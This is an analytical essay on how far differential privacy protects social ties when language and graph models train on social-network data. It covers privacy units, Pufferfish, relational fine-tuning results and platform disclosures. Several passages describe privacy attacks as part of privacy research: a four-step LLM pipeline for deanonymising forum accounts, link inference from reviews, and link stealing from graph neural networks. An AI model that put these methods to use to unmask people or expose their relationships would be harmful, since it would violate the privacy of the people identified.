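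For Ben's 300 posts, group privacy gives an ε of 600. Ganesh's direct calculation for groups would give a smaller figure, but not a useful one. With VaultGemma's settings, training would use each post about four times, so some 1,200 clipped gradients could push the model towards the same association between two names. Learning what many sequences have in common is what private training is supposed to do. (Strictly, the tags show that Ben writes to Ana, not that she follows him. Few attackers would care about the difference.)

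### Lists of names

Record-level privacy can be stronger than edge-level privacy when the whole list of accounts a person follows fits in one sequence. Replacing Ana's page with one that lists nobody, or 150 other accounts, counts as a single change. The ε = 2 guarantee therefore also covers how many accounts she follows and how many of them belong to the patients' forum. For that page, the guarantee resembles Task and Clifton's out-link privacy, although other people's pages may include some of the same ties.

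The guarantee is weaker for a follow list that is too long to fit in one sequence. At six tokens per name, a sequence of 1,024 tokens holds about 170 names, so a list of 3,000 accounts fills 18 sequences. If 60 of those accounts belong to patients and are scattered through the list, the pattern they form has an ε of up to 36.

Even one new follow can change all 18 sequences. If the site puts the newest name at the top, every other name moves down, and some text crosses each boundary between sequences. A developer could avoid this by sorting the names into fixed blocks, but it would be simpler to remove such lists before training, since they teach a language model little except who follows whom.

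### When the graph chooses the text

Suppose a developer trains only on posts by accounts with at least 1,000 followers. Carla has 999 until Ana follows her, and then all of Carla's posts enter the training data. An attacker who knows the other 999 followers, and can detect Carla's posts in the model, learns that Ana follows Carla. The record-level budget doesn't cover this, because the datasets with and without Ana's follow differ in all of Carla's records. The same problem arises if the developer repeats posts in proportion to their authors' follower counts.

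Fixed-graph privacy treats the pattern of who is involved as public, so a tie that leaks through the selection goes uncounted there too.

The developer could include account selection in the privacy guarantee by adding Laplace noise to each account's follower count before applying the 1,000-follower threshold. The noise would change a count by two followers on average, which hardly matters at that threshold. One follow changes one count by 1, so the selection has an ε of 0.5 for that tie. If one training record also states the tie, the total ε is 2.5.

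### Route by route

The table gives the combined ε for a tie or group of ties when each privacy unit has ε = 2. The edge-level and node-level columns show what those guarantees would cover if a developer managed to train a text model under them.

| How the tie reaches the model | Record-level | User-level, by author | Fixed-graph | Edge-level | Node-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's page lists Deniz | Covered, 2 | Covered, 2 | Wording only, 2 | Covered, 2 | Covered, 2 |
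| Ana's and Carla's pages both show their tie | Weakly, 4 | Weakly, 4 | Wording only, 2 | Covered, 2 | Covered, 2 |
| 300 posts by Ben tag Ana | Not covered, 600 | Covered, 2 | Wording only, 2 | Covered, 2 | Covered, 2 |
| 300 friends each mention Ana and Ben together | Not covered, 600 | Not covered, 600 | Wording only, 2, if tagged | Covered, 2, if labelled | Covered, 2, if tagged |
| One sequence lists 60 of Ana's ties | Covered, 2 | Covered, 2 | Wording only, 2 | Each tie, but 120 for all | Covered, 2 |
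| A list of 18 sequences contains the 60 ties | Not as a group, 36 | Covered, 2 | Wording only, 2 | Each tie, but 120 for all | Covered, 2 |
| The developer selects text by follower count | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Only if the budget includes selection | Only if the budget includes selection |
| Readers infer the tie from other people's text | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

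"Wording only" means that the guarantee covers what a record says but not who is involved in it. Ganesh and colleagues think that leaks through a correlation between the two are unlikely for email. But the text of a follower page is a list of the people involved, so the correlation is perfect and their conclusion about email doesn't apply.

User-level privacy works well for Ben's posts because he wrote all 300 mentions, but it fails when the mentions come from 300 different people, as might happen after a wedding.

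For private messages between two people, a platform could get close to edge-level privacy by limiting the number of records per pair instead of per person. Each message belongs to exactly one pair, so removing everything between Ana and Ben frees no room for anyone else's messages and can't start the chain reaction that undermines the per-person limit. With a limit of three records per pair, the developer needs enough noise to hide three records changing together. A message among three people belongs to three pairs, though, so the chain reaction becomes possible again.

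### Ties that nobody wrote down

Carla and Deniz don't follow each other, and no post mentions them together. But they write about the same Thursday climbing class, complain about the same café within minutes of each other, and stop posting for the same two weeks in August. Someone who read all their posts would probably conclude that they know each other.

Suppose the only clues to a friendship are six posts, and someone has access to the model but not to the posts. Group privacy then gives an ε of 12 for the six together, which is a weak limit. It would be much tighter for one or two posts. Differential privacy sets no comparable limit on what the model learns from thousands of strangers, such as that people who share a class, a café and a holiday are usually friends.

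Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala made this kind of inference central to their 2011 paper *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*. Their theorem uses a weak definition of usefulness: an algorithm is useful if its output lets someone reliably distinguish between at least one pair of datasets. Suppose a secret, as unpredictable as a coin toss, determines which of those two datasets exists. Anyone who knows this can almost always infer the secret from the output. No useful algorithm can therefore keep every secret under every possible account of how the data arose, so a promise about inference has to assume something about the data.

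Social networks were among their main examples. If someone introduces two people who become friends, that friendship stays in the graph after the introducer is removed. The amount of such evidence depends on how the network grew.

Hehir, Niu and Slavković (2025), in *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy*, apply the point to single relationships. They show that edge-level privacy doesn't always stop an attacker from inferring whether a particular tie exists, though many papers say it does. In their example, a hive has two queens, and every other pair of insects is more likely to cooperate if the queens do. With 100 insects and probabilities of 60% and 40%, about 2,970 pairs cooperate if the queens do and about 1,980 if they don't. Edge-level privacy at ε = 2 adds noise of average size 0.5 to the published count, so anyone who sees the count can tell whether the queens cooperate.

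The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows about every pair except the queens. This attacker learns almost nothing new from the published count, because they can already infer the queens' secret from the rest of the hive. An attacker who knows nothing about the other pairs learns the secret from the count. The usual claim that DP protects even against somebody who knows everything else therefore doesn't imply that it limits what less informed people can infer.

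Hehir and colleagues prove that edge-level privacy limits inference about a single tie if all ties form independently, which friendships don't. They also prove a weaker result for networks with some dependence. If learning whether a tie exists changes the probability of any arrangement of the other ties by at most a factor of e^α, then an edge-level guarantee of ε limits inference about that tie to a factor of e^(ε+α).

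This bound can be too loose to be useful. In one common type of network model, each mutual friend multiplies the odds of a tie between two people by a constant. If the constant is 1.5, then α is at least 200 in a network of 1,000 people, because two people could have hundreds of mutual friends. The tie may still stay private, but the bound gives no assurance that it will.

### Pufferfish

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's alternative is a framework called Pufferfish, in which the developer writes down what the guarantee is supposed to hide. It needs a list of secrets, the pairs of secrets that an attacker should not be able to tell apart, and a set Θ of accounts of how the data might have arisen. For Ana, s₁ could be "Ana follows Carla" and s₂ "Ana doesn't follow Carla". An algorithm A satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if, for every output ω and every account θ in Θ under which both secrets are possible,

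$$\Pr_\theta[A(D)=\omega\mid s_1]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr_\theta[A(D)=\omega\mid s_2]$$

and the same holds with s₁ and s₂ swapped. In ordinary DP, the dataset is fixed and only the algorithm's noise is random. Here the dataset D is random too. If Ana's following Carla makes it likelier that they post about the same concerts, the probability on the left includes those posts.

As Li and colleagues note, Pufferfish and DP coincide when the records are independent. When they aren't, the amount of noise Pufferfish needs depends on how strongly they are connected. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (Song, Wang and Chaudhuri, 2016) provided the first method that works for any choice of secrets and accounts. It adds noise in proportion to how far the secret can shift the distribution of the answer. In the hive that shift is about 990 pairs, so at ε = 2 the noise averages about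 500 instead of 0.5.

The cruder remedy is to treat everyone whose data are connected as a single unit. Protecting all 4,950 pairs in the hive this way would add noise averaging nearly 2,500, about as large as the count itself. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) says this noise becomes unmanageable as groups grow.

Pufferfish would be much harder to apply to a language model than to a count. The developer would have to describe how friendship affects what people write about, where they go and when they post, and then bound the effect on every gradient. If the real network fell outside Θ, the guarantee wouldn't apply to it. It seems unlikely that anyone could write a credible Θ for a whole social network, though it might be possible for one narrow secret in a small dataset.

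### Was DP ever meant to stop this?

In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Changchang Liu, Supriyo Chakraborty and Prateek Mittal argue that differential privacy fails on social network data because it implicitly assumes that records are independent. They built an attack on Gowalla, a network where people shared their locations, and used a person's friendships to infer that person's location from differentially private answers. Their proposed stronger definition adds noise according to how closely two people's records are related. They acknowledge that it handles only relationships between pairs of records and requires knowing exactly how strong each relationship is.

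Frank McSherry, one of DP's inventors, objected in the comments below their post. He wrote that DP doesn't assume that records are independent, and that its guarantee still holds when they are related. The guarantee is that nothing bad will happen to people because they took part. In McSherry's terms, DP protects "your secrets", which others can learn only if you share your data, but not all "secrets about you". For example, a relative who publishes their genome reveals a good deal about yours, and you may have no right to stop them.

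One detail in that exchange supports him. Liu confirmed that their measure shows some leakage even at ε = 0, when the published answers contain no information about the data. The attacker must then be learning from the friendships alone, so at least part of the measured leakage doesn't come from the private release.

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, by Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and seven colleagues (2021), makes a similar argument about the US census. Critics had shown that they could predict people's ethnicity from names and addresses about as well with differentially private census data as with the older kind. The paper replies that this is what should happen. For example, if researchers established that smoking causes cancer before Mr S was born, inferring that he has a higher risk because he smokes does not use his medical records. Kifer has since moved towards this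 view. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which he co-wrote, objects to comparing what an attacker knows before and after a release, because that counts every general discovery as a violation.

The reply is convincing about smoking, and about the observation that people who share a climbing class are often friends. It is less satisfying for ties, because it depends on whose secret a tie is. Hehir and colleagues ask whether a relationship between two people is the secret of one, the other, or both. If Ana withdraws all her data, Carla's page still lists her. McSherry's promise holds, since Ana's data did no harm, but it would do little to reassure her.

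They add that it is hard to say what choice edge-level privacy is supposed to protect, because people don't normally decide whether a single edge goes into a dataset. Node-level privacy at least corresponds to a person's choice to join or stay away. Record-level privacy for text has the same weakness as edge-level privacy, perhaps more severely, because nobody decides whether to contribute a run of 1,024 tokens.

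### Text in the prompt

An attacker who already has people's posts can put them in the prompt, even if the model hasn't memorized them. A privacy guarantee on training doesn't limit what the model infers from those posts. Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, cites an overview of 327 studies that inferred personal attributes from ordinary data. The attributes it lists include family and relationships, health, religion and income.

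Identity is the best-tested case. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to match LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They used 987 people who had linked the two themselves, and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the forum side. Their attack has four steps:

1. A language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
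2. A search compares the summaries numerically and finds the 100 most similar accounts.
3. A model picks the likeliest of these or gives up, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. The attacker keeps only the matches in which the stronger model is confident enough.

With 1,000 candidate accounts, the attack found 68.3% of the people while 90% of its answers were correct. With 89,000 candidates, it still found 55.2%. An older method based on lists of attributes found 0.1%. In a separate test, an AI agent with web search received a description of each of 338 forum users and identified 67% of them, again with 90% of its answers correct, for $1 to $4 per person. The descriptions left out the user's own name but kept the names of people the user was connected to, so those connections may have helped the agent identify some users.

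The test users had all linked their accounts publicly, and people who want to stay hidden presumably reveal less. Every forum account in the matching test also had a true match to find. In another test, with Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues estimated that the share they could identify would fall to about 9% if only one account in 10,000 had a match. The amount of text matters too. In an experiment that matched people by the films they discussed, the attack identified 3% of those whose two profiles shared one film and 48% of those whose profiles shared ten or more.

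Ana is at risk because she has a second account in the patients' forum. An attacker who links it to her main account also learns that everyone she talks to there is a contact of hers. This can happen even if no single post states any of those ties and the model never trained on them.

Memorisation could explain part of the result, since the models had probably seen Hacker News in training. Lermen and colleagues doubt that memorisation explains most of it, because performance improved when they let the model reason for longer, and because LinkedIn profiles are probably not in the training data. They also write that DP was designed for structured databases and doesn't account for attacks like theirs. That criticism is a little unfair, because the main obstacle is that nobody added noise to the posts.

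Reviews can reveal friendships more directly. In *When Behavioral Data Betray Users*, Leng, Chen and colleagues (2026) inferred ties from reviews and ratings on Yelp, a site for rating local businesses, without using a language model. Yelp publishes its users' friend lists, so they could check their results. According to McCombs School of Business' *Online Reviews Risk Cyberattacks*, an account from Leng's university, the study covered 4,299 reviewers in Louisiana and Pennsylvania. The attack found 49% of the true ties while wrongly flagging 10% of unconnected pairs, and 63% while wrongly flagging 20%. Review length was the most useful clue. When their friends write longer reviews, some people write longer ones too, and others write shorter ones.

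A false-positive rate of 10% is high for detecting ties, because most pairs of people are strangers. The 4,299 reviewers make about 9.2 million pairs. If each reviewer had ten friends among the others, and the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates held for every pair, it would flag about 10,500 real ties and 920,000 false ones. Being flagged is therefore poor evidence that two particular people know each other. A criminal may still profit from the list by sending fake messages from supposed friends. Leng and colleagues estimate a return of 109% on a campaign of 500 attempts.

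Their defence adds differentially private noise to the reviewing data before the platform releases it. The noise made the inferred ties less accurate and turned the estimated profit on smaller campaigns into a loss. DP can therefore help against inference from published data, but only if the noise is added to the data the attacker receives. DP-SGD adds noise to the model and does not change the posts.

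### What nobody seems to have tested

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model on posts from a network with known ties and measured how many of those ties the model reveals, with or without DP. GPT-2 leaked the names of six people in a chat, which shows that a model can expose ties, but researchers found that leak by accident while searching for memorised text of any kind.

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026), the closest experiment, gave 11 open models two stated relationships among three people or things and asked about a relationship that followed from them. The tasks included family trees. Models with enough parameters answered reliably in most settings, even with names they had never seen. So if one post says that Ben is Ana's brother and another says that Deniz is Ben's son, a model with both in its prompt can probably work out that Deniz is Ana's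 nephew. Friendship doesn't follow from other friendships in this way, and the experiment didn't test whether models can recall relationships from training.

A direct test would be fairly easy to design. An auditor could invent pairs of users, add training records that state each pair's tie once, twice, ten times or a hundred times, and hold back similar pairs for comparison. The two groups would need to match in shared interests and number of mutual friends, because otherwise the auditor could mistake good guesses for memorization. Training with DP at several privacy budgets would then show how quickly protection weakens as mentions accumulate, and whether it weakens as fast as the group privacy bound allows.

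## What changes when a model is trained on the relations themselves?

The operator of Ana's network may want a model that suggests whom to follow, and the obvious training data are the existing ties. In ordinary language model training, a tie enters the training data only if someone's text mentions it. Here each tie is itself a training example that the model is meant to learn from.

In *Privately Learning from Graphs with Applications in Finetuning Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained language models this way, including Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. The model turns each person's text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Each pair of people gets a score based on their embeddings, and the training, called relational fine-tuning, raises the scores of linked pairs above those of unlinked pairs.

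Each training example is a group made up of one linked pair, with score z₊, and k unlinked pairs, called negatives, with scores z₁ to z_k. The loss is

$$\ell=-\ln\frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+}+e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a group pairs Ana with Carla, whom she follows, and with four strangers. If all five scores are equal, the loss is ln 5, or 1.61. If Carla's score is 2 and the strangers' scores are 0, the loss falls to 0.43. After training, the model can score two people who weren't in the data from their texts alone, so the operator can make suggestions to someone who has just joined.

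Fixed-graph privacy is of little use for a model trained on the relations themselves. *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (Bobocea and Smith, 2026) describes a messaging platform that trains a model to predict which users communicate. An attacker could rank pairs of users by the model's predictions and work out somebody's contacts. Fixed-graph privacy wouldn't prevent this because it covers the messages, and the attack would work even if the platform had replaced every message with the same public text.

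### One tie in many loss terms

DP-SGD works because removing one unit changes only one clipped gradient. In relational fine-tuning, whether this holds depends on where the negatives come from. Drawing them from the rest of the batch takes the least computation. Suppose a batch contains the ties Ana–Carla, Elif–Farid and Grace–Hugo. The developer can pair Elif with Carla and Hugo as negatives, and Grace with Carla and Farid.

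Removing the tie between Ana and Carla then deletes Ana's group and also takes Carla out of the other two. Clipping limits each group's gradient to length C, but a gradient that changes can reverse direction, which shifts the sum by up to 2C. In a batch of 32 ties, removing one could therefore change the sum by C plus 31 times 2C, or 63C, while DP-SGD's usual noise is designed to cover a change of only C.

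Choosing negatives at random from pairs known to be unlinked has a similar flaw, because the developer has to check the list of ties to find those pairs. Once Ana follows Carla, their pair can no longer be used as a negative, so any group that would have included it changes.

### Edge-level training

Yin and colleagues solve this by drawing the negatives from the full list of users, without looking at the ties or the rest of the batch. Removing Ana's tie to Carla then changes only Ana's group. The developer clips the gradient of each group as a whole, and the standard accounting for DP-SGD applies.

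A random draw will sometimes pick a real friend. If Ana has three ties among 100,000 users, this happens about three times in 100,000 draws. In a test without privacy noise, Yin and colleagues compared independent negatives with in-batch negatives on BERT, a smaller language model. The share of correct first choices changed by −1.5 to +0.4 percentage points across four datasets, so the change in sampling reduces accuracy very little.

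Memory is a bigger practical obstacle. With four negatives, a group has five pairs, or ten texts, each up to 32 tokens long in these experiments. Storing a separate gradient for every token would take hundreds of copies per group. The team instead stored two small factors for each token and multiplied them together once per group, which gives the same summed gradient.

The resulting guarantee is edge-level and covers only the list of ties used as training labels. If Ana's profile text names the accounts she follows, including Carla's, that text also exposes her tie to Carla during training, and the guarantee doesn't cover it there. An operator would have to remove such lists from the texts before training.

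Randomised response is a simpler way to get edge-level privacy. Before training, it randomly changes some pairs from linked to unlinked, or the reverse. It works badly on sparse graphs. One of the training graphs has 101,952 research papers and 285,991 citations, so nearly all of its 5.2 billion pairs are unlinked. At ε = 10, it flips about one pair in 22,000, which adds some 236,000 false citations. At ε = 4, it would add more than 90 million. Yin and colleagues could not run it at ε = 4, and at ε = 10 it did much worse than their method.

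### Making the person the unit

Huang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Relational Learning with Entity-level Privacy Guarantees*, tried to protect a person and all of that person's ties together. Ana may be in some groups because of her own ties and in others because the developer drew her as a negative. If she leaves, the groups built on her ties disappear, and somebody else replaces her in the others. With ordinary clipping, each group that disappears can move the sum by up to C, and each group where she is replaced can move it by up to 2C. In the worst case, Ana is a negative in every group in the batch, and the sum can move by 2C times the batch size.

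Their method has four parts:

1. Before training, randomly drop ties until nobody has more than K. The main experiments use K = 5.
2. Put each remaining tie in the batch with a small probability, as in ordinary DP-SGD.
3. Draw all the batch's negatives from the list of users without replacement, so that nobody is drawn twice.
4. Clip each group's gradient according to how often the people in it appear in the batch.

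If f(u) is the number of groups in the batch that contain person u, the limit for group i is

$$\lVert\bar g_i\rVert\le\frac{C}{2\,\max_{u\in i} f(u)}$$

If Ana is in three groups, each can contribute at most C/6, so together they contribute at most C/2. The other C/2 allows for the person who replaces her where she was a negative example. Without the rule in step 3, there could be many such replacements.

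The privacy budget also needs a new calculation. The standard analysis of subsampling assumes one independent draw, but here the number of negatives depends on how many ties the developer happened to draw. Huang and colleagues prove a bound for this case, which works because only the number of ties matters and not which ones they are. If the batch contains ℓ ties, the bound uses

$$\Gamma_\ell=1-(1-\gamma)^K\Big(1-\frac{\ell k}{n}\Big)$$

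where γ is the probability of drawing each tie, k the number of negatives per tie and n the number of people. Γ is roughly the chance that one person with K ties is in the batch at all. In their standard numerical example, with a million people, five million ties and γ of one in 100,000, a batch has about 50 ties and 200 negatives. Somebody with five ties is then in about one batch in 4,000, and four times out of five it's as a negative.

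However, the proof has a gap. Removing Ana changes how often other people appear, and therefore the clipping limits of groups she isn't in. Suppose her ties to Ben, Carla and Deniz are all in the batch, and each of those three also has one other tie in it. With Ana in the batch, Ben, Carla and Deniz each appear twice, so the gradients for their other ties have a limit of C/4. Without her, the limit rises to C/2. If those gradients point the opposite way from hers, removing her moves the sum by 1.25C, but the noise covers a change of only C. Such clusters are rare in a small random batch, so a repaired proof might need little extra noise, but the published proof doesn't establish the stated privacy budgets.

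The cap in step 1 causes the same problem as contribution bounding did for shared messages, because removing Ana can make the cap admit a tie between other people. Huang and colleagues' theorem compares graphs that differ only in the removed person's own ties, so it applies to the graph after capping. Calling the result node-level privacy for the original network overstates the guarantee.

Bobocea and Smith's method avoids this problem. It extends the stable edge count described earlier, which one person can change by only a limited amount, to gradients. It first rewrites each gradient as a longer list of numbers, none of them large, and then computes a stable sum for each position in the list. The guarantee holds for every graph, including those where people exceed the cap. In predicting votes from comments on Wikipedia and sorting Reddit comments into categories, the method was about as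 accurate as training with fixed-graph privacy at the same privacy budget.

Their method is slow, though. A model with about 27,000 parameters took around five hours to train on 50,000 Reddit examples, compared with nine minutes for fixed-graph training. The method also handles only examples that involve two people, but a group with one linked pair and four strangers involves six. Bobocea and Smith have partly answered Ganesh and colleagues' question about whether node-private training is possible, but nobody seems to have used it yet to train a language model to score pairs.

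### What the protection costs

The edge-level paper's four authors also worked on the node-level one. The two papers use the same four datasets and the same baselines, so their results can go in one table. The nodes are research papers linked by citations, or Amazon products that customers bought together. In each test, the model trained on one graph and predicted links in another. For example, the US results come from a model trained on Chinese papers, and the clothing results from one trained on sports products. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's first choice from a batch of 256 was the right partner, where random guessing would score 0.4%.

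| Llama 2, seven billion parameters | US papers | Chinese papers | Amazon clothing | Amazon sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.24 | 5.21 | 19.45 | 6.13 |
| Fine-tuning without privacy | 32.80 | 45.65 | 41.01 | 29.21 |
| Edge-level, ε = 10 | 24.07 | 34.58 | 40.16 | 29.54 |
| Edge-level, ε = 4 | 22.55 | 32.50 | 39.67 | 29.25 |
| Node-level, ε = 10 | 18.23 | 26.15 | 34.82 | 22.96 |
| Node-level, ε = 4 | 15.69 | 23.66 | 32.69 | 21.20 |
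| Node-level, ε = 4, ordinary clipping | 9.73 | 17.96 | 28.00 | 13.86 |

On the Amazon data, edge-level privacy loses very little of the improvement from fine-tuning. At ε = 4, it keeps 94% of the improvement on clothing, while node-level privacy keeps 61%. On US papers, the shares are 64% and 40%. Lowering ε from 10 to 4 reduces the improvement much less than switching from edge-level to node-level privacy.

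Rows with the same ε don't represent the same level of protection. If a node has five ties, an edge-level ε of 4 becomes 20 for all five together under group privacy, whereas a node-level ε of 4 is meant to cover all five. By this comparison, the accuracy lost at node level brings considerably more protection.

The noise and the tighter clipping make node-level training less accurate, not the cap on ties. When Huang and colleagues capped the graph at five ties per node and trained without privacy, the score rose from 32.80 to 39.68 on US papers and fell only from 41.01 to 38.73 on clothing. They suggest that the cap stops the model from overfitting to nodes with many ties. Because the cap raised the score on US papers, the noise and clipping reduce accuracy there by more than a comparison with the table's non-private row suggests. The last row shows how much the frequency-based clipping helps,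 though some of that advantage might disappear if a corrected proof required more noise.

Smaller differences also affect the comparison. Both teams set δ to one divided by the number of training ties, but Huang and colleagues counted the ties after capping, which gives a larger δ. For the clothing test, their δ is at least 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ for edge-level training. Yin and colleagues' Llama runs labelled ε = 10 used ε values between 7.91 and 8.83, so their method may do slightly better at a true ε of 10 than the table shows.

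A smaller model can outperform a larger one under these guarantees. With node-level privacy at ε = 4, the 110-million-parameter version of BERT scored 28.00 on Chinese papers, more than four points above Llama, which has over 60 times as many parameters, although Llama was clearly better on clothing.

These results come from graphs of citations and products, not people. Citations are public. Someone who bought ten items together could be responsible for up to 45 links between products, and edge-level privacy would protect each link separately rather than the customer's whole purchase. Node-level privacy here protects a product. The experiments show roughly how much the noise reduces performance on graphs of this size and density. They can't show whether a model would learn friendships as well under the same noise. Friendships may be harder to predict from profile texts than citations are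 from titles.

### An attack that barely works

Yin and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell which citations a model had been trained on. The attacker knows the papers' texts, obtains their embeddings from the model, and guesses that two papers with similar embeddings were linked in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 5%, random guessing would identify 5% of the real links.

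| Training | US papers, true positives | Chinese papers, true positives |
|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| Edge-level, ε = 10 | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Edge-level, ε = 4 | 6.0% | 4.7% |

The rates fall as privacy gets stricter. This is very weak evidence that the method reduces leakage, though the team treats it as support, because the attack barely beats guessing even against a model trained without privacy protection. On Chinese papers, it does worse than guessing against the private models. At ε = 4, the formal guarantee allows a true-positive rate of up to 98%, so a result of 6% hardly tests it. The team did not run the stronger kind of attack, which trains many comparison models, because it would have taken too much computation with a model this large.

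The reported p-values are also extremely small, around 10⁻⁸² without privacy and 10⁻⁴⁶ at ε = 4 for US papers, so the scores of training and non-training links differ by more than chance would explain. With enough pairs, though, even a tiny difference produces a tiny p-value, so these p-values are weak evidence of how many links an attacker could identify.

For a social network, the more serious worry may be that the model can predict relationships, as it was trained to do. At ε = 4, edge-level training raised the share of correct first choices on unseen US papers from about 4% to 23%. If a model learned friendships equally well, anyone who could query it with two profiles could better guess whether their owners know each other, even if those people's ties were never in the training data. Edge-level privacy limits only how much any single training tie adds to this ability.

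Withholding particular relations from the data has the same weakness. *Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports an attack on published graphs from which the owner had deleted sensitive relations. The attack used the remaining relations to recover up to 74% of the deleted ones in the more realistic of the paper's two settings.

### When the neighbours' data are an input

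Relational fine-tuning uses the ties to adjust the model's parameters, but the trained model computes a score from two texts alone. A graph neural network also uses the ties when it makes predictions. To classify Ana as a real person or a fake account, for example, its first layer combines her data with the data of everyone she is tied to. A second layer adds data from their contacts.

An attacker can use a graph neural network's predictions to guess which nodes are linked. He, Jia and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* that two linked nodes tend to get similar predictions because each node's data feed into the other's prediction. In their simplest attack, the attacker guesses that two nodes are linked if their predictions are close, which requires no access to the model's parameters. One possible attacker they describe is an outside company that builds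 a fake-account detector for a social network and sees the detector's outputs.

More background knowledge makes the attack stronger. On Citeseer, a citation network, an attacker who knew the nodes' attributes and some of the links, and had a similar dataset to practise on, reached an AUC of 0.977, where random guessing gives 0.5. An attacker with only the attributes still reached 0.878. He et al. describe that version as measuring the distance between two nodes' attributes, so much of the success may come simply from guessing that similar papers cite each other.

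Another type of attack better distinguishes leakage from guessing. As *GRID* (2025) explains, the attacker changes one node's data and checks whether the prediction for another node changes. If altering Carla's profile changes the network's prediction for Ana, information is probably flowing between them along a tie.

Adding language models to graph neural networks seems to make link stealing easier. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, attacked 42 combinations of graph network and text features, using data that included Instagram and Reddit. Networks that used features from language models were consistently more vulnerable than those that used simpler text features. But better text features also make it easier to guess who is linked to whom, so higher attack scores don't necessarily mean the networks reveal more of the ties they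 were given.

Private training is harder for these networks because one person's data spread through the graph. If everyone has at most five ties and the network has three layers, Ana's data can affect the training examples of up to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 other people. Saha, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Privately from Graphs*, reduce this spread by dropping ties at random each time they build an example. If they keep each tie with probability 1/4, a three-tie route survives with probability 1/64, and the expected number of affected examples falls from 155 to about five. They prove how much privacy this adds. In one calculation with three layers and 1,000 training steps, ε stayed below 10, compared with about 1,000 when every tie was kept.

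Saha and colleagues tested the method with one layer and a cap of five ties. On a Reddit graph at ε = 2, their best network scored 76.7, compared with 59.9 for a private network that ignored the ties and 94.8 for the best network without privacy. Using the ties therefore still improved the score when they were protected. On Facebook networks, the score was 37.6 with the ties and 33.3 without them, but the first figure varied by about seven points between runs, so the benefit there is uncertain. They use the version of node-level privacy that keeps the set of people fixed, so it doesn't hide whether Ana has an account.

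These methods don't solve the problem of in-batch negatives. Yin and colleagues note that private graph networks mostly limit how data spread between neighbours and assume that each node has its own term in the loss. When the loss compares linked with unlinked pairs, one tie can still affect many terms. A system that feeds a language model's embeddings into a graph network and trains both to predict friendships would need protection both in the spread of data between neighbours and in the loss.

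Training a graph network with DP-SGD also doesn't protect the ties it uses to make predictions after training. Saha and colleagues kept their training and test nodes separate, so the private ties weren't an input at test time. But if an operator runs the network on the live graph, Carla's data enter Ana's prediction without noise, and an attacker who can alter Carla's profile can still look for the effect.

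## Who uses these guarantees, and what does the law ask?

Meta, X and LinkedIn train AI models on their users' posts, and Reddit licenses its users' posts to AI developers. None of the four appears to have published a DP guarantee, with a privacy unit and an ε, for that training. They may use DP without announcing it, but then Ana has no guarantee to check. The published guarantees for language models cover other text, such as VaultGemma's pretraining data and what people type on Google's keyboard.

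### What the platforms disclose

Meta lists publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts among its training data. It says its privacy measures may include de-identifying some data, removing duplicates and applying "privacy and safety safeguards", which it doesn't describe. Clark (2023) adds in *Privacy Matters* that Meta filtered out websites that often share personal information, left out private posts, and tuned its models to make them less likely to repeat one user's private details to another. These measures probably reduce leaks, but none of them limits what an untried attack could extract. The attack on ChatGPT recovered memorised text that similar tuning had hidden.

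Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) states that the company uses adults' public posts and comments in the EU to train AI, and that people can object. An objection covers only accounts that the user has linked in Meta's Accounts Centre. Meta also warns on the objection form that it may still use information about objectors in other people's public posts. If Ana's network had the same form, her objection would remove her bicycle advertisement but could leave Ben's reply about her surgery. She would also have to object again for an unlinked account in the patients' forum. User-level privacy has the same gaps when the developer attributes each post only to the account that wrote it.

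According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks privacy policies, X's policy of May 2026 lets the company train AI models on "the information we collect". An earlier Engadget article, *Here's how to stop Grok's AI models using your tweets for training*, reported that Grok, the chatbot on X, was not trained on posts from private accounts. The FDPIC, Switzerland's data protection regulator, found that X has let users opt out since July 2024 and that this satisfies Swiss law. xAI, Grok's developer, wrote in a December 2024 policy that its service also collects follower numbers, likes and replies, but did not say that it trains on them. If Grok looks up this data while answering a question, the data reaches the model through the prompt, where differentially private training would not protect it.

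LinkedIn uses more data about relationships. Since November 2025, its training data have included posts and profiles, including endorsements and recommendations from other members, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn expands AI training to include user data starting November 3*. Open Terms Archive's *LinkedIn shares data with Microsoft and its subsidiaries to train AI models* found that LinkedIn had also added "people and companies you follow" to the data it can use for AI features. LinkedIn says it uses "privacy enhancing technologies" to redact or remove personal data, according to The Express Tribune's *LinkedIn is training AI models on user data*. Redaction protects only the details the software recognises. The DPC, Ireland's data protection regulator, says LinkedIn's extra measures sufficiently addressed its concerns, but that it has not approved the training or found it compliant.

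Privacy International mentions a licence between Reddit and OpenAI, and Reddit announced one with Google in February 2024. A licensed feed can include account names and show which post answers which. Scraping often loses this information, so a licensee is better placed than a scraper to offer user-level or fixed-graph privacy. The platforms are best placed because they already hold the labels these guarantees require.

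### When does a model count as anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. Developers therefore have a strong reason to argue that a trained model contains no personal data, even if its training text did.

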